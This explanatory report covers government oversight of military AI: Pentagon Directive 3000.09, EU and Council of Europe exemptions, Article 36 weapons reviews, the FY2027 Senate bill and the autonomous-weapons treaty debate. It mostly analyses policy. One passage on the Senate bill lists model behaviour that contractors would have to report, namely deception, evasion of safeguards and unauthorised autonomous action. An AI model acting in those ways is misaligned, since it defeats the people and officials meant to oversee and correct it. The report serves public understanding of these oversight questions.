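# Government Oversight of Military AI and International Coordination on Frontier AI

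## What military AI, frontier AI and government oversight are

Military AI is any AI system that armed forces use, from logistics software to weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, also includes cyber operations, surveillance and intelligence analysis in its *Frequently asked questions* on the subject. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of developing them. The two overlap because defence ministries now buy versions of the models the public uses.

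Governments face the linked questions of whether the AI systems that armed forces and other state bodies use come under government oversight, and how states could coordinate regulation of the most capable models, which a small number of companies build.

Governments do oversee military AI, but mostly from within. They own the systems and command the people who use them. Most AI laws exclude military uses, so oversight comes instead from legal reviews of new weapons, internal directives, and legislative committees that meet behind closed doors. The public sees little of this oversight. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) reviews a book in which the legal scholar Ashley Deeks concludes that, in the United States, only the executive branch has set substantive rules for its own national security AI.

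### Four kinds of system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. For example, once a sailor switches on the close-in gun that defends a warship against missiles, it fires at whatever its sensors match to the profile of an incoming missile. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) puts such guns in the same category as mines and some loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target). A weapon can be autonomous without containing any AI. Its defining feature is that the user does not choose, and probably will not know, exactly what will trigger a strike or when. The ICRC also observes that a human operator supervises almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time, and that militaries mostly use them where there are no civilians.

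Which weapons count as autonomous is less settled than the definition suggests. The main American policy, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines them in nearly the same words as the ICRC but excludes mines and cyber weapons. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) calls the lack of an agreed meaning a critical gap.

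A decision-support system proposes targets or actions to a person who decides. For example, it may search drone footage and give an officer a list of suspected rocket launchers. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish these systems from autonomous weapons by how harm comes about. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a bus as a tank may fire at once, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software hurts nobody unless a person acts on it. Decision-support software is therefore sometimes safer, and the ICRC accepts that well-designed tools of this kind may help to reduce civilian harm. But Blanchard and Bruun also point out that these tools influence many more stages of an operation than a weapon does, including the early stages when planners draw up target lists.

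Defence ministries also buy general-purpose models. In December 2025 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) opened a platform, GenAI.mil, with a special version of Google's Gemini. According to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, that version is allowed to handle sensitive but unclassified information. Fortune (2026) reported that the platform had 1.7 million users, in a workforce of about 3 million, when the Pentagon added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok. Once bought, the same model can draft a memo or, if someone connects it to targeting software, suggest what to bomb. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, was proposing targets for the 2026 campaign in Iran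 from inside Maven, a military software system made by Palantir.

The last group is automated systems run by civilian agencies, such as software that flags suspicious benefit claims, helps police search for a face, or checks travellers at a border. These systems can be subject to different checks from the others. Patel recounts that an independent federal board with access to classified information reviewed the use of facial recognition at American airports and issued a report on it. Domestic agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security also publish inventories of some of the AI they use. A White House memorandum of October 2024 required agencies to compile similar lists of high-impact national security AI, but did not provide for publishing them.

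### What oversight consists of

Government oversight is a public body's power to set rules for a system, inspect it, and stop or punish its misuse. It can be divided into four parts: a rule, a reviewer independent of the user, access to information, and the power to stop the system. A government can have some of these without the others. Directive 3000.09 is a good test case.

The directive requires designers to build each weapon so that the people in charge of it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has never had a clear definition. The rule is also internal policy rather than a statute, as Rosen (2026) stresses in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, so the department that must follow it can rewrite it. A bill that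 the Senate Armed Services Committee drafted in June 2026 would put the review process into law and spell out what the phrase means. For instance, weapons would need a way to terminate an attack and a record of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The Pentagon reviews its own autonomous weapons. Unless an exemption applies, three senior Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. Only government employees and serving military personnel may sit on the working group that advises them. The review can still be rigorous without being independent. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published before the policy was revised in 2023, described the process as "incredibly rigorous". However, outsiders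 who cannot see the reviews cannot confirm this.

Secrecy weakens oversight most by restricting access to information. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, examined the legislative bodies that oversee secret or military work in Australia, Britain, France, Germany, India and the United States. All but the Indian one have some legal claim to classified material, but the statutes that grant it often exclude ongoing operations. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, for example, may consider a particular operation only if both it and the prime minister are satisfied that the operation is not part of anything ongoing. Malik and colleagues conclude that at most one of the six, the American intelligence committees, could lawfully receive a report on an autonomous cyber operation when it is authorised, and then only if the operation ran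 under intelligence law. Under military law, Congress gets a quarterly briefing on cyber operations, and the Pentagon has 48 hours to notify it of a raid to kill or capture a specific person.

This count depends on the researchers' own reading of the statutes and covers only cyber weapons, though three separate runs of a language model on the same statutes produced the same total. Deeks's "double black box" is an opaque AI system inside a secret programme. Even with full access to the files, a legislator may not be able to tell that AI played a part in a failure, let alone why.

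Under the directive, the power to stop a system belongs to the officials who can withhold approval, but the deputy secretary of defence can waive the whole procedure in cases of urgent military need. Outside the Pentagon, a legislature can refuse funding and a court can sometimes forbid a practice. A committee that learns of an operation after it has ended can only affect future operations.

### Regulator, customer and operator at once

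Most regulation is designed for a regulator that is separate from those it regulates, as a food inspector is from a restaurant owner. With military AI, one government, and often one department, can fill both roles. The Pentagon wrote the rules in Directive 3000.09, buys Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, and is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

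The combination especially weakens independent review, because whoever judges a system also wants to have it. Patel gives the small example of chief AI officers at American national security agencies, who must both promote AI and make sure that it is well tested and respects people's rights. When these duties conflict, no outsider decides between them. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applies the Pentagon's procedure for buying software to an imaginary AI targeting program. The Pentagon has plenty of guidance on responsible AI, but the procedure does not require a plan for human oversight or a review to check for one, so each program office decides how far to apply the guidance.

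Governments also influence AI companies as their customers. Axios's *AI policy's new power center* (2026) describes the Pentagon as the federal government's biggest technology buyer, whose contract terms can become de facto rules well beyond military systems. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered that its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Tillipman objects that this makes the government the first interpreter of what is lawful, and often the only one at the moment of use. A company that disagrees can pursue a dispute, but it may not be resolved until months or years after the use.

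A state can still check itself. The board that examined airport facial recognition belongs to the executive branch but is independent of the agency it examined. The Senate draft would charge the Pentagon's own testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, with making sure that autonomous weapons work as expected under realistic conditions. Such offices need staff and money, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds.

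### Oversight is not human control

Human control is a person's ability to understand, direct and stop a particular system. People often use the term interchangeably with "government oversight", which causes a lot of confusion.

Human control of a weapon is separate from government oversight of it. If a pilot watches an armed drone's camera feed throughout the flight and fires every missile by hand, the drone is exempt from the senior review in Directive 3000.09, which does not cover weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. Those weapons go through a legal review and the ordinary purchasing process. If the CIA flies the drone, the directive does not apply at all, a gap that Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, given the agency's active role in using armed drones. There may be other checks, such as the briefings on covert action that Congress receives.

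An autonomous weapon may undergo extensive oversight yet be under little human control when it fires. American policy allows a weapon that has passed both senior reviews and satisfied lawyers, testers and engineers to select and engage targets without further operator input once a commander activates it. CSIS noted that the directive had never required a "human in the loop", and the 2023 version did not add such a requirement.

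Human control can also be nominal. People tend to trust a machine's output, which psychologists call automation bias. Blanchard and Bruun warn that this bias can lead operators to passively approve whatever the software recommends. Asking only whether a human made the decision will not detect this, so a reviewer would also want to know how long the operator had to decide, what information they could see, and how often they rejected a recommendation.

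Some governments also require a named person to answer for the system, which is separate from both control and oversight. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out Australian defence policy, which requires an accountable officer for each function that uses AI and does not let that officer pass the accountability to a machine. This gives a reviewer somebody to question, but does not establish a reviewer.

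### Frontier AI, alignment and compute

Frontier AI models are among the most capable of their time, so a model can leave the category when better ones appear. They are also general-purpose. The same model can write software, summarise intelligence or explain chemistry, so rules for particular uses, such as weapons, cover only part of what it can do. This generality is also why some people want governments to regulate the development of the models themselves.

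Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers train a modern model on data and reward good results rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and it may learn something that scores well in testing but goes wrong in use. Developers and users may also want different things. A company can train its model to refuse certain requests, while an army wants it to carry out any lawful order. Rosen reports that the Pentagon told its staff in its January 2026 strategy memo that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

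Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run AI. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. For large language models a common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text in its training data. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the 10²⁵ threshold at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Regulators use compute as a measure because it depends on chips and electricity, which they can count, whereas nobody can measure capability directly. But compute is only a rough guide, because better methods get more capability out of the same number of operations, and an army needs far less compute to run a finished model than the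 company needed to train it.

### Why one state's rules may not be enough

When one country fails to prevent harm, other countries can suffer it too. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malicious software that spread by itself far beyond Ukraine and did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries. Malik and colleagues use the case to show how little domestic review such operations get. NotPetya was not an AI system, so it is evidence only about software that spreads without further orders. But no law in the other countries could have given their legislators a say in its release. Countries that depend on foreign suppliers are also exposed to decisions made abroad. When the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, Rosen pointed out that Britain's Ministry of Defence was exposed too, because it got Anthropic's models through Palantir.

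Competition puts any company or state that restrains itself alone at a disadvantage. In March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he hoped the government would tolerate the company's safety measures to get its models, but expected at least one rival to offer, in effect, "We'll do whatever you want". States reason similarly about each other. Rosen ties the Pentagon's preference for speed over safeguards to its wish to outpace China, and Deeks doubts that Congress will scrutinize military AI while both parties regard it as the key to winning a new cold war.

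National rules alone could cover most frontier AI development, because the leading developers are concentrated in the United States and China. But each government would have to limit its own companies, and perhaps its own armed forces, without knowing whether the other had done the same.

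## Which rules cover military and other automated systems, and which exempt them

AI laws that exempt armed forces differ in how far the exemption extends, which matters a great deal for police, border and intelligence agencies.

### The European Union's AI Act

Article 2(3) of the EU's 2024 AI Act exempts AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity", so a software contractor working for an army is exempt on the same terms as the army.

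The military exemption depends largely on the word "exclusively". Suppose an army commissions software that spots people in drone footage. The act does not apply while only the army uses it. If the army lends it to the border police, even temporarily, the act applies, according to recital 24, and the police must ensure that the software complies. (Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law that guide courts but create no duties themselves.) If the maker sells the software to both armies and police forces from the start, the maker must comply, although the armies' own use stays exempt. If an army buys a product already on sale to civilians, the army's use is exempt whether or not it modifies the product.

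It is less clear who decides what counts as national security. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about phone and internet records, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But the ruling depended on duties imposed on private telecoms companies, and the AI Act's exemption expressly covers private companies. The ruling may therefore do little to restrain a government that relabels a policing tool as a national security one.

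Civilian state bodies have no general exemption. The act treats many of their systems as high-risk, including software that helps decide benefit claims, assess evidence for the police or examine asylum applications. The maker must manage risks, check the training data, keep technical documentation, test for accuracy, and build in automatic logging and human oversight. The public body must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register its use in an EU database, though police and border agencies register in a section the public cannot see. A national authority can demand the documents and order a system off the market. So a civilian system would have all four parts of oversight: a rule, an independent reviewer, access to information and the power to stop it.

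These high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for most of the uses above. The proposal did not change the military exemption.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. It takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and it binds only states that ratify.

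Article 3 excludes defence entirely: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." A state also "shall not be required to apply" the convention to national security activities, on the understanding that it still respects international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions. An intelligence agency that uses AI to choose people for surveillance is therefore subject to a legal condition that does not apply to an army's targeting software. But the condition is weak because the convention gives no outside body the power to inspect the agency.

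Other public authorities, and companies acting for them, must assess and reduce the risks of their systems, document them, and give people a way to challenge harm. Each state must also have an independent body to oversee compliance.

### American rules for federal agencies

The main American rules for government AI are in M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. They are strictest for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and write an impact assessment before using it. It must then monitor the system, train the staff who use it, ensure that a person can intervene, and let people harmed by a decision appeal it. An agency that cannot meet these conditions must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

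The memorandum does not cover national security systems. Federal law defines these as systems that are classified, form part of a weapon, serve intelligence work or the command of forces, or are critical to a military mission. The last category excludes routine payroll, finance, logistics and personnel software. The American exemption therefore depends on the system rather than the department that uses it, so the civilian rules cover an unclassified Pentagon program that screens job applicants.

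President Trump changed the rules for the exempt systems on 5 June 2026. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave officials 90 days to write a separate policy for AI in national security systems, which should match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". It also provided for a classified annex and rescinded the Biden administration's October 2024 memorandum and accompanying guidance. This ended the requirement to inventory high-impact national security AI, as well as outright bans on some uses, such as removing people from decisions to use nuclear weapons.

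### Legal review of new weapons

Recital 24 of the AI Act justifies the military exemption partly on the ground that international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for lethal force. The most relevant procedure in that law is the weapons review, required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare", it must determine whether using it would be illegal "in some or all circumstances".

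The treaty does not lay down a procedure. A review along the lines of the ICRC's 2006 guide would go roughly as follows for a loitering munition that hunts air-defence radars:

1. The reviewers decide whether it is a weapon, means or method of warfare, and whether it is new to their state. A munition that another army has used for years is still new to the buyer.
2. They establish what it does and how the armed forces expect to use it, from design documents, test results and draft instructions. They do not have to foresee every possible misuse.
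3. They look for a treaty that bans this kind of weapon outright, as treaties do for chemical weapons and blinding lasers. They would not find one for radar-hunting drones.
4. They apply the general rules. The weapon must not cause unnecessary suffering, and its users must be able to aim it at a military target and limit its effects. Here the reviewers would want to know how often the munition mistakes an airport's radar for a military one.
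5. They approve the weapon, reject it, or approve it with conditions, such as a ban on using it near civilian airports.
6. If the state later changes how the weapon works, they review it again.

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, France, China and Russia. The United States, Israel, India and Iran have not, although the Pentagon reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Article 36 does not require a state to publish its reviews, show them to anyone or use independent reviewers. The reviewers are normally the state's own military or ministry lawyers.

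The fourth step is hardest to apply to systems that learn from data. Engineers can measure how widely shells scatter on a test range and expect much the same result in battle, but the error rate of image-recognition software depends on the images it processes. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites early tests of Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, in which it correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy dropped to 30% in snowfall. A lawyer who approved such software based on summer trials would know very little about whether using it in winter was lawful.

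Software updates complicate the sixth step. Retraining a model can fix one kind of error and introduce another, even though the weapon looks the same. The treaty does not specify how large a change must be to require a new review. Lawyers would delay urgent fixes if they reviewed every weekly update, but without any further review, the original approval would soon no longer match the software in use. One option is to freeze the software after approval and release updates in batches, each with its own tests and legal review, though this would not work for a weapon that keeps learning in the field.

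The first step can also exclude software from review entirely. A program that ranks targets for an officer does not fire anything, so a government may conclude that it is not a weapon, means or method of warfare.

### Directive 3000.09

A U.S. Department of Defense directive requires a procedure for autonomous weapons in addition to the legal review, but it does not ban any weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that some American defence leaders argue the country may have to build lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

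The central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is deliberately loose. American diplomats explained in a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons that no fixed level suits every situation. A gun that shoots down missiles over open sea may need only a sailor to switch it on, while a drone over a city may need much more human judgment. The flexibility is sensible, but it makes the standard hard to enforce, because almost any arrangement can be appropriate in some situation.

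Senior officials must approve the weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval comes from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further input from an operator. If its operating state changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again. A working group from the Pentagon's policy, acquisition, research, testing, AI and legal offices and the Joint Staff advises on the approvals, according to DefenseScoop (2023).

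Several kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews even though they are autonomous:

- Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt, provided they fire at equipment such as missiles rather than at people.
- Since 2023 the same has applied to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.
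- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers, are exempt too.

Early research needs no senior approval, because the first review comes just before a weapon enters formal development. The waiver for urgent military need can cover one or both reviews, as SOFREP reported, but the Pentagon's separate policy on legal review still applies.

The effect of the senior reviews is hard to judge. In FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, confirmed that no part of the Pentagon had yet triggered the full process, though the directive was about ten years old. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the process, or the exemptions had covered every proposal.

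Trump's memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. A yearly review could keep the definitions from becoming outdated, but it also gives the department a regular opportunity to relax them. The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, but also for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would manage the risks if a new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan proposed changes to the directive's definitions.

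### Britain, China and France

Britain's arrangement is similar but worded differently. The Ministry of Defence's internal rules on AI, Joint Service Publication 936, require "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. A related British policy paper calls for "meaningful human control", and NATO's principles require "appropriate levels of judgment and care". All these phrases concern human control rather than government oversight. Article 36 also requires Britain to review new weapons, and the ministry's own lawyers carry out the reviews.

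China's published rules mostly apply to civilians. Its 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public in China, so they exclude a model that only the military uses. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, the Central Military Commission, the top military body of the Communist Party and the state, makes the rules on military data. China is bound by Article 36 but has published little about how it reviews weapons. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks, it described the autonomous weapons that concerned it as ones that nobody can stop once they have started, which excludes any weapon with a working off switch.

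France has an unusual advisory body, the Defence Ethics Committee, which includes both civilians and officers. In 2021 it advised the government to reject fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted partly autonomous ones under conditions. The committee is more detached than a purchasing office would be, but it can only advise.

### The framework in the Senate defence bill

The most ambitious attempt to put such rules into American law is in the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June 2026. The draft's main AI provision, section 1647, would cover autonomous weapons and AI the military uses in targeting. The second category goes considerably beyond Directive 3000.09. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for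 Targeting and Planning* that the Pentagon would now need some governance for the software it had used to plan strikes in Iran.

The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Commanders or operators must be able to understand the situation in which the system is operating, supervise it, ensure that it complies with the law, and intervene and terminate an attack. The Arms Control Association reports that each system would therefore need a fail-safe mechanism that allows manual control, enough monitoring data for the people in charge of it, and records of its targeting data and logic.

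Reviewers would sort systems into two tiers according to how much human judgement the risks call for. The military would test the systems in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, and train operators to question and override them. It would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Aviation regulators have long used near-miss reports to find faults before they cause deaths, and the repository could serve the same purpose if units report honestly.

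The Senate draft would flatly prohibit the Pentagon from using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets. Existing law is weaker. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* describes a clause in the fiscal 2025 act that makes it US policy not to let AI compromise nuclear safeguards.

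Section 1634 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would apply to contractors with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts, if they or the maker of the model they use have spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years. They would have to report "materially concerning model behavior", which includes deception, evasion of safeguards and unauthorised autonomous action. They would have to notify the defence secretary within 72 hours of learning of an acute national security risk, and the secretary would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees. This section would do more than any other provision to give legislators timely information, but it relies on companies to report problems in products they are trying to sell.

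The committee assembled much of this from rival bills, which Just Security compares.

| Bill and sponsors | Main requirement | Distinctive detail |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act (Coons, Reed) | The Pentagon tests and certifies autonomous weapons that use AI | Exempts weapons that the defence secretary finds safer than the alternatives and that people supervise continuously, unless Congress objects |
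| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly) | Design, testing and training help commanders to understand and control a weapon | The Pentagon keeps records of targeting decisions |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act (Schiff) | A designated commander answers for each engagement or class of engagements | Tests include a realistic civilian presence |
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Bans AI from nuclear launch, from some domestic surveillance, and from lethal force without human judgement | The secretary may waive the lethal-force ban in extraordinary circumstances if the system errs no more often than people |
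| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Sets up controls and audits for high-consequence military AI | The Pentagon may delay telling Congress if disclosure would endanger national security |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act (Kelly, Cotton) | The Pentagon studies how AI affects military skills | Sets no limits on weapons |

The committee took most of the text from the Coons–Reed bill and large parts from Kelly's. It included Slotkin's three bans but not her waiver, so its version is stricter than hers. It left out Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than other Democrats wanted.

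If the framework became law, the Pentagon could no longer remove the basic requirements by rewriting its own directive. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Kelly's provision would in effect override the rewrite that Trump ordered. That probably overstates its effect, because the statute would set only a minimum and the department would still decide what level of judgement is appropriate for each weapon.

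None of the bills specifies how much time or information an operator needs before approving a target, so humans could still be in control in name only. Just Security also found that none systematically requires assessing the harm a particular AI system might do to civilians.

On 14 July the Senate failed, by 50 votes to 46, to clear the way for debate on the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House version, passed on 22 July by 216 to 212, would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and tell the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 to address responsibility, testing and human intervention. It leaves most of the detail to the Pentagon. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticised the House draft for not strengthening the requirements for human control. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*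 (2026) describes a separate bipartisan bill from July that would also write human oversight of AI weapons into federal law.

The two chambers must agree on one text before the president can sign it, and the House has added another possible point of dispute by attaching an unrelated bill on voter eligibility. The Senate framework had got through committee, but nothing in it had become law by 22 October, when the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to put robust safeguards in the bill. The Senate draft also recommends a command for robotics and autonomous systems. Vincent reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed the Autonomous Warfare Command in early October without waiting for the bill.

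### From public chatbot to target list

One model can fall under several of these regimes during its life. In a June 2026 court filing that Just Security cites, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to work in Maven. The military used Maven in that period to strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. The maker of a similar model could sell it in both the United States and Europe.

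**The company trains the model.** If the company plans to sell the model in Europe and the training compute passes the AI Act's threshold, the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission then has a rule and some information, but no power to forbid the training. American federal law does not require permission to train a model, so all four parts are missing at the federal level for this step, although some states have their own laws.

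Europe's oversight is most complete when a company sells its model to the public. The maker must document the model. If the model poses systemic risk, the maker must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, run its own evaluations and order a model off the market. The United States has no comparable standing rule or reviewer, but the government can sometimes still stop a product. In June 2026 it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and Anthropic withdrew both models for all users.

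When a European defence ministry buys a public AI model, the maker's duties for that model continue, but the ministry's military use is exempt. The ministry can read the maker's general safety documents, which probably don't cover targeting. In the United States, the civilian memorandum covers unclassified clerical uses but not weapons or command systems. The military uses have no independent review in either place. Under some contracts, the company has been an informal check because it could refuse certain uses or switch the model off. Under NSPM-11, US agencies must ensure that no supplier can disable or materially alter a system without the government's approval. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, reads the order as also requiring agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A European ministry could still agree to such limits.

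**Officers use it to rank targets.** Neither the AI Act nor the Council of Europe's convention applies. Article 36 requires a review only if the government counts the ranking software as a means or method of warfare. Directive 3000.09 does not require a senior review, because a person still chooses what to strike. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. The officers must still obey the laws of war, which require them to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions. Few rules cover the software itself, and there may be no independent reviewer or outside access to its records. The commanders who use it hold the power to stop it. Section 1647 would fill some of these gaps with a review, records and an incident repository, but the Pentagon would run all three. CSIS proposes going further and treating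 the software that links sensors, decisions and weapons as a weapon system.

If a European ministry later gave the same ranking software to its border police to pick out boats or vehicles carrying migrants, the AI Act would apply again. Once the high-risk rules are in force, the police would need logs, human oversight and an assessment of the effect on people's rights, none of which the act would have required while the army used the software to choose whom to bomb.

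## Whether autonomous weapons need a new treaty

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Since 2014 governments have discussed whether to write one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular weapons, such as incendiaries and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. All sides agree that the law of armed conflict covers autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether that law is enough.

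### The case for existing law

In a working paper of 4 November 2026, the United States argued that nobody has shown that autonomous weapons need new legal limits, and that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use it properly (summarised by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026). It accepts a non-binding document, which states could revise as technology and military practice changed, and could apply at once instead of waiting for parliaments to ratify a treaty.

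Russia wants less than that. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the Russian delegate saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions and said the weapons have large advantages under the law of war. Russia agrees that humans should control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. At the same meeting, India warned against stigmatising a new technology or holding back legitimate research.

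On this view, the commander who launches a weapon stays responsible for what it does, as with a shell or a torpedo. The case against a ban is humanitarian as well as military. Soldiers fire on civilians out of fear, fatigue and anger, and a machine that made fewer mistakes would save lives, so a ban could do harm.

### The case for new rules

The ICRC, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots and a large group of states reply that the existing rules assume a person judges each attack in its circumstances. According to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), users of an autonomous weapon "likely will not know who or what will be struck". Because the existing rules are general, each army has to work out how much human judgement is enough. Austria warned in September that many different national interpretations could undermine the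 law.

The ICRC has proposed two bans and a set of limits since 2021:

- **Unpredictable weapons.** States would ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
- **Weapons that target people.** States would ban the design or use of autonomous weapons to apply force against persons.
- **Everything else.** States would restrict the types of target, the duration, area and scale of an attack, and the situations of use, for instance to places without civilians. A person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene in time and switch it off.

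A warship's anti-missile gun would remain lawful under this scheme, and a munition that hunts radars might too, within limits on where and for how long it operates. A drone that searches for infantry by body shape would be banned. A drone that hunts army trucks is harder to classify, because it aims at an object but its user expects to kill the driver. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, also wants both bans. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that he would include weapons that target people in practice as well as by design, which might cover the drone that hunts trucks.

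### The argument for a treaty, premise by premise

The laws of war require an attacker to tell soldiers from civilians, weigh civilian harm against military gain, foresee what a weapon will do, and answer for the result. Supporters of a treaty argue that a weapon which picks its own targets makes each duty harder to fulfil, in ways the general rules do not address.

Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects. Software can recognise many radars by their emissions and tanks by their shape, though not reliably in all conditions. A person's legal status is harder to detect, because soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and a civilian farmer may carry a rifle. Opponents of a treaty reply that the duty falls on the user, not the machine. They argue that a commander who cannot trust a drone to recognise surrender must not send it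 where people may surrender, and that the law already forbids weapons that nobody can aim at a military target. This argument is convincing for attacks on objects but much less so for attacks on people, because soldiers may surrender on almost any battlefield, and a commander who followed this rule could hardly ever launch the drone. Distinction therefore supports the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people far better than new limits on anti-missile guns.

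Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". No formula exists for this comparison, and the facts can change within minutes. Suppose a munition circles for two hours in search of a mobile radar, which then parks beside a school. The commander would have weighed the attack before anyone knew where the radar would be.

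The reply is that commanders often judge an attack's likely harm in advance. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a distant bridge cannot see who will be crossing it when the missile lands. With an autonomous weapon, the officer can assume the worst case for the whole search area and hold back if the harm would be excessive. This works when the area is small and the time short, but over a city for a whole day, assuming the worst case would rule out nearly every launch. The reply therefore depends on the same limits on area and duration that the ICRC proposes. The remaining dispute is whether to make those limits specific legal duties or leave them to the commander.

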